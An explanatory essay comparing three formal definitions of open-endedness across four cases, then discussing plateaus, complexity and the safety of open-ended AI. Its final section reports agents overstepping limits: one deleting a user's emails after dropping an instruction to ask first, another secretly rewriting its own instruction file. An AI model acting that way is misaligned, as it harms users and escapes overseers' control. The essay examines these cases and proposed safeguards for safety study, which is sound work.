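Logs from a finite run can explain why growth slowed, but they can't show that it would otherwise have continued forever. That claim also depends on what counts as growth. Three recent formal definitions of open-endedness give different verdicts on the same systems, and four cases bring out the differences:

- a noisy television that shows random static
- a counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on
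- a finished POET run, meaning one whose walkers can already cross every course it is able to make
- a finite game such as Go, played by a program that improves by playing against itself

### Always something new

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended from an observer's point of view if, at every point in time, it will still go on to produce something the observer counts as new. The observer can be a person or a program, such as one that scores novelty by distance.

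An open-ended process has to produce infinitely many distinct things, because the definition requires at least one more however many it has already produced. Any process limited to a finite set therefore fails. Go fails because it has finitely many positions, and a finished POET run fails because it has no new challenges left. A counter that runs forever passes because every number differs from the ones before it.

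Whether the television keeps showing anything new depends on the observer. A person to whom all static looks alike would see nothing new after the first moment. A program that compared every pixel would keep finding new frames for an extremely long time, but it would eventually run out. A screen of 100 black or white pixels, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible frames.

Sigaud and colleagues accept that the counter is a trivial success. They also describe an agent that aims for higher and higher speeds, each closer to its top speed. Its goals never repeat, but it soon has almost nothing left to learn. They suggest using a stricter observer, or requiring the process to keep producing new kinds of goal as well as new goals of the same kind. POET could not meet the second requirement by widening gaps.

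*Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a 2025 overview, describes a similar scale from earlier work by Banzhaf and colleagues. Variation is a new instance of a known type, innovation adds or changes a type, and emergence adds a new concept for describing types. Variation alone doesn't make a system open-ended, because it only explores a fixed space. A wider gap in POET is variation. NELL's new relation between drugs and side effects is closer to innovation. NELL might have shown emergence if it had learned to attach dates to its beliefs, which its format had no place for.

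Nobody can confirm that a real system meets the definition, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, because that would mean watching it forever.

### Surprising at first, predictable with study

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) replaces "new" with two conditions on how well an observer can predict later artifacts, such as courses or games, from earlier ones in a sequence. Let ℓ(t, T) be the average error of the observer's model on artifact T after the observer has seen the first t artifacts.

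- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). If the observer stopped learning at time t, then however badly it predicted one artifact, it would eventually meet another that it predicted worse.
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction of those still to come.

In this invented table of errors, novelty makes the numbers rise from left to right, and learnability makes them fall from top to bottom.

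| Artifacts seen so far | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Television static isn't novel, because every frame comes from the same random distribution, so an observer that stopped learning would do equally badly on all later frames. Constantly switching to random new channels may surprise the observer each time, but the sequence isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help it predict the next one. The counter stops being novel once the observer has worked out the rule and predicts every number perfectly.

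Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended to a person predicting its courses. Mutation keeps the courses surprising, but each mutation is small, so a person can learn to predict a course from its ancestors. They expect POET to stop being open-ended once the walkers can cross every possible terrain. They call a system finitely open-ended if it stays both surprising and learnable up to a given time horizon, and they put that horizon at about a month of training for DeepMind's AdA agent. A finished POET run was also finitely open-ended, up to its plateau.

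Whether AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended for Hughes and colleagues depends on the observer. It kept finding winning moves that experts thought unlikely, and experts who studied its play got better against it, so for them it was both novel and learnable. A player who already knew the perfect strategy would never be surprised by its moves, and an average player would at some point stop learning from them. A system can meet both conditions without having explored everything. Hughes and colleagues cite a search that found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat strong Go programs.

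The novelty condition only requires the error to keep rising, by however little. Errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy it forever, though the differences would soon be too small to matter. A system could therefore slow almost to a halt and still count as open-ended, much like the agent that approaches its top speed.

### Useful information at a steady rate

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything, and they propose a definition based on reward instead. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward that depends on the arm and on chance.

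Their central quantity is the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ:

B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing an arm A whose average reward is at least ρ.

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the arms, and the mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the choice A depends on those facts. Suppose that one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. An average reward of 0.5 requires no information, since choosing by coin flip achieves it. An average reward of 1 requires one bit, and 0.75 requires only about 0.19 bits.

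An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards over the first T rounds grow in proportion to T. Each stretch of improvement therefore requires more useful information.

A bandit with finitely many arms can't meet this condition. Ten binary digits can name any one of 1,024 arms, and choosing an arm never takes more information than its name, so the bit-equivalent never exceeds 10 bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove the general bound, log₂ of the number of arms. It holds even if a single pull reveals a payoff to infinitely many decimal places, because the extra digits don't help the agent choose a better arm.

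Having infinitely many arms is not enough either. An agent can try at most T arms in T rounds, so if the arms' average payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, the bit-equivalent grows no faster than log T.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that does qualify. It amounts to an infinite row of switches with unknown values that average −1. The agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. About 16% of the switches have a positive value, so there are always more good ones to find. Thompson sampling is a standard method in which the agent draws a guess from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. It fails here because every guess gives infinitely many untested switches a positive value, but turning on an untested switch loses 1 on average. An agent that considers only the first M switches can never exceed M bits. An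 agent that gradually considers more switches achieves steady growth, much as POET moves on to harder courses only when its walkers are ready.

Rewards don't have to grow without limit. A variant in which every reward is 0 or 1 also qualifies.

The table applies all three definitions to the four cases. Zhu and Van Roy define open-endedness only for bandits, so their column treats each strategy or controller as an arm and each whole attempt as one pull.

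| Case | Sigaud and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Zhu and Van Roy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy television | Depends on the observer, and never on a finite screen | No | No, information earns nothing |
| Counter | Yes | No, once the observer knows the rule | No, counting higher needs no new information |
| Finished POET run | No | Only up to its plateau | No, finitely many controllers |
| Go by self-play | No, finitely many positions | Yes for a human expert, no for a perfect player | No, finitely many strategies |

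A POET walker has about 2,800 parameters, stored at 32 bits each. These allow at most 2⁸⁹⁶⁰⁰ different networks, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed 89,600 bits. Any learner with fixed memory has a similar cap. But the cap doesn't show when progress will stop, and POET's walkers probably stop improving long before they reach it.

This is the best of the three definitions for a builder who wants a learner to improve, because neither trivial tasks nor noise can satisfy it. But it doesn't cover environments that change, as POET's courses constantly do, or that have a state the agent can alter. Zhu and Van Roy leave these cases to future work.

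### A finite machine has to repeat itself

One argument against unlimited growth needs no definition of novelty. Its premises are:

1. The system has finitely many possible states.
2. Its current state completely determines the next one.
3. Nothing from outside affects it.

A system with six states must return to an earlier one within six steps, and from then on it repeats. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) define part of a larger system as showing unbounded evolution if it goes longer without repeating than its Poincaré recurrence time, the maximum possible in isolation. They also require innovation, meaning a sequence of states that no isolated version of that part could produce under a fixed rule.

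In one example, a six-state system follows one of two rules. Starting from state 3, it visits two states under the first rule and only one under the second. When an outside system switches between the rules, the six-state system can go 13 steps before repeating.

One test of the idea used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to their neighbours. One row, the "organism", could change its rule over time. The test compared three ways of changing it, using seven cells.

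| What changes the organism's rule | Share of runs that met both conditions |
|---|---|
| Its own state and that of an equally large environment | 1.06% |
| The environment's state only | 0.7% |
| Random flips | 0.00047% |

The share for the first method rose to 5.34% when the environment was two and a half times as large. The other two methods produced no such runs with eight cells. Feedback between a system and its surroundings therefore works better here than outside disturbance alone. This fits the case for coevolution, though these are very small systems.

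The word "unbounded" is misleading here because the organism and its environment together are still a finite machine. With seven cells each and 256 possible rules, they have about 4.2 million joint states, so they must eventually repeat. Adams and colleagues show that one part can postpone repetition by drawing on another.

The recurrence argument is sound but matters little in practice for real learners. The networks of POET's 20 active walkers alone take up about 1.8 million bits, which allows 2 to the power of 1.8 million states, and POET plateaued long before it could have visited them all. López-Díaz and colleagues similarly describe life on Earth as effectively open-ended, because the biosphere is finite but has shown no clear sign of running out of new forms in about four billion years.

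They also report a proof that systems with infinitely many states, which don't meet the first premise, can be open-ended only if their behaviour is undecidable. This means that no single procedure can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about what such a system will do.

### When the tasks run out

A more practical argument for a limit is that if a task format can express only finitely many meaningfully different tasks, the supply of new ones must eventually run out.

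Wang and colleagues attribute POET's plateau to these limits of the domain. They write that the algorithm is "arguably unbounded" and could continue in a domain without them. They are right that nothing in POET's loop requires the supply of obstacle courses to run out. But the loop also contains a walker with a fixed body and a network of fixed size, and either could stop growth in a richer domain. Nasir and colleagues' results already suggest this for the network.

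Endless growth requires an infinite task space, but that alone is not enough. The counter has infinitely many tasks but nothing to learn. There are also infinitely many Python programs, yet the self-play solver that Pu and colleagues trained on them stopped improving within a few hundred steps.

### Parts that can't learn

Mitchell and colleagues, who developed NELL, warn that a never-ending learner may plateau if some of its parts can't change, because further improvement may then depend on changing those parts. NELL learned new extraction patterns and rules, but it used a fixed procedure to find noun phrases in text. If that procedure missed a phrase or cut it in the wrong place, better classifiers could not fully correct the error.

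A fixed part causes a plateau if performance depends on it, the other parts improve until it holds them back, and only changing it can help after that. The second condition is the uncertain one, because other parts can sometimes compensate. For example, if the fixed part cuts text into phrases, a classifier could learn to reject the badly cut ones.

Making everything learnable may not remove the limits on growth. Eurisko could change its own heuristics, which were fixed in AM, but it then depended on its vocabulary of labelled parts growing too. Some component, such as the hardware or the rule for accepting changes, will probably always stay fixed. It is useful for a builder to find out which fixed part currently limits the system.

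### New forms without greater complexity

A system can keep producing new things without producing more complex ones. Adams and colleagues' definition of innovation does not require complexity to increase, and López-Díaz and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether open-endedness should require an increase. In Sharma's Genesis simulation, activity continued while complexity levelled off.

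Even where complexity rises, the cause may simply be that variation spreads. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued this about natural evolution in *Full House* (1996). Life began close to the simplest possible form, so variation had room to spread only towards greater complexity. The most complex organisms became more complex over time, but bacteria remained the most common form of life, and Gould saw no general tendency towards complexity in evolution. The rival view is that selection drives the increase, for example when predators and prey adapt to each other.

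If selection drives complexity upwards everywhere, the simplest forms should become more complex too, and descendants should usually be more complex than their ancestors. If complexity only spreads, the minimum should stay the same while the maximum rises. The biologist Daniel McShea reviewed the evidence for animals in 1996 and found good support for a general trend only early in their history and for only one of four kinds of complexity.

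POET has the same built-in floor. It starts with flat ground, and gap width and stump height can't fall below 0, so random changes alone would produce harder courses over time. The admission test also raises difficulty, because it rejects courses that have become too easy for the walkers. A builder could separate the two effects by starting a run halfway up the range of difficulty, where random changes alone would produce easier courses about as often as harder ones.

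Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulate a case in which spreading is not enough. A society's technology and its problems are two strings of 0s and 1s, and length stands for complexity. Each proposed change removes, flips or adds a digit with equal probability, so proposals have no bias towards longer strings. The society then adopts the change either at random or only if it improves the match between the strings. Its resources are

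R = C_S · E − C_T · (1 − E),

where C_S and C_T are the lengths of the problem and technology strings, and E is how well they match, from 0 to 1. With both strings 20 digits long, a match of 0.9 gives 18 − 2 = 16 units. A match of 0.4 gives 8 − 12 = −4. Resources pay for further changes, so a society that runs out stops developing.

Most simulated societies ended this way. Open-ended growth was extremely rare and happened only when technology and problems influenced each other, with enough randomness to keep disturbing the match between them and enough selection to restore it. The result depends partly on the assumption that a poor match does more harm when the technology is complex. It is still a reason for caution about POET and its successors, since changing tasks and solvers together doesn't make lasting growth likely.

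### Superhuman AI and safety

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence, a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human, must be open-ended, because finding solutions that people haven't found requires creating and testing new knowledge. They call this skill experiential, because the system has to keep adapting to what it has already produced. They doubt that a fixed dataset could teach it, since records rarely show how ideas and inventions developed. In their view, open-ended algorithms can make the discoveries, using large models trained on human data to judge what people would find interesting.

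Hughes and colleagues make a good case that open-endedness is a promising route to superhuman AI, but not that it is essential. They concede that a suitable dataset could exist in principle, and claim only that nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance. A system could also be superhuman without being endlessly open-ended if it learned to beat people at a wide but fixed range of tasks and then stopped improving, as a perfect Go player would. In 2024 they expected the gains from scaling up models on passive data alone to plateau soon. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, so the progress of current models doesn't cleanly test that prediction.

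In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) use the same definition to warn that a safety certificate for an open-ended system can expire. The novelty condition guarantees that an observer who stops learning today will later meet artifacts that are harder to predict, so someone who tests the system today can't foresee everything it will do. Formally, a certificate expires when one future artifact falls below an accepted level of expected harm but a later one exceeds it. Sheth and colleagues add that these systems have no fixed objective to guide them, and that their long chains of small changes make failures hard to trace.

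Novelty, as defined here, is not enough to show that a system is dangerous. A strange new way of walking can be hard to predict and still harmless. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting, which weakens the case for danger. Together, the two conditions give strong reason not to rely on a single test of a system, and fairly good reason to monitor it continuously.

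Sheth and colleagues take their real cases from OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's behalf. One agent was working through an email inbox when its memory filled up, and it dropped an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. Neither agent meets the formal definition, and Sheth and colleagues present them as precursors. The email case is better evidence about agents with limited memory than about open-endedness. The second case is closer to open-endedness, since the agent was altering its own instructions.

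Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw's public collection of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that growth can outpace security work, but it doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because better automatic checks could improve safety without slowing the system down.

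Sheth and colleagues answer three objections. The first comes from researchers who expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in long, loosely constrained runs. The second is that open-ended search can make AI models safer by finding their weaknesses. They agree, but say that the same search can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The third is that controls would be ineffective or would slow useful work. They reply that early analysis can prevent both harm and hasty regulation later.

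They are less clear about timing. They say the risks need attention before further development, but in reply to critics they ask only for safety analysis before deployment and deny wanting broad limits on development. The second position is easier to defend because some safeguards depend on how the system works. Hughes and colleagues also make this point and recommend developing safety and open-endedness together.

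Hughes and colleagues also argue that safety and usefulness largely coincide. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't learn from it, so it is no longer open-ended by the paper's definition. But the system can keep improving anyway, as AlphaGo's successors did after ordinary players could no longer learn from their moves. Someone would have to monitor whether people still understand the output and be able to halt the system when they don't.

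Sheth and colleagues propose safeguards that include limits on how far each new artifact can depart from earlier ones, human review before the system builds on an artifact, and isolation from the outside world while oversight methods mature. They also suggest adding safety constraints to minimal criterion coevolution. In POET, the admission test would then reject unsafe tasks as well as ones that are too easy or too hard. The safety check would have to stay reliable on tasks unlike any earlier ones, which is harder than checking whether a walker has reached the end of a course.
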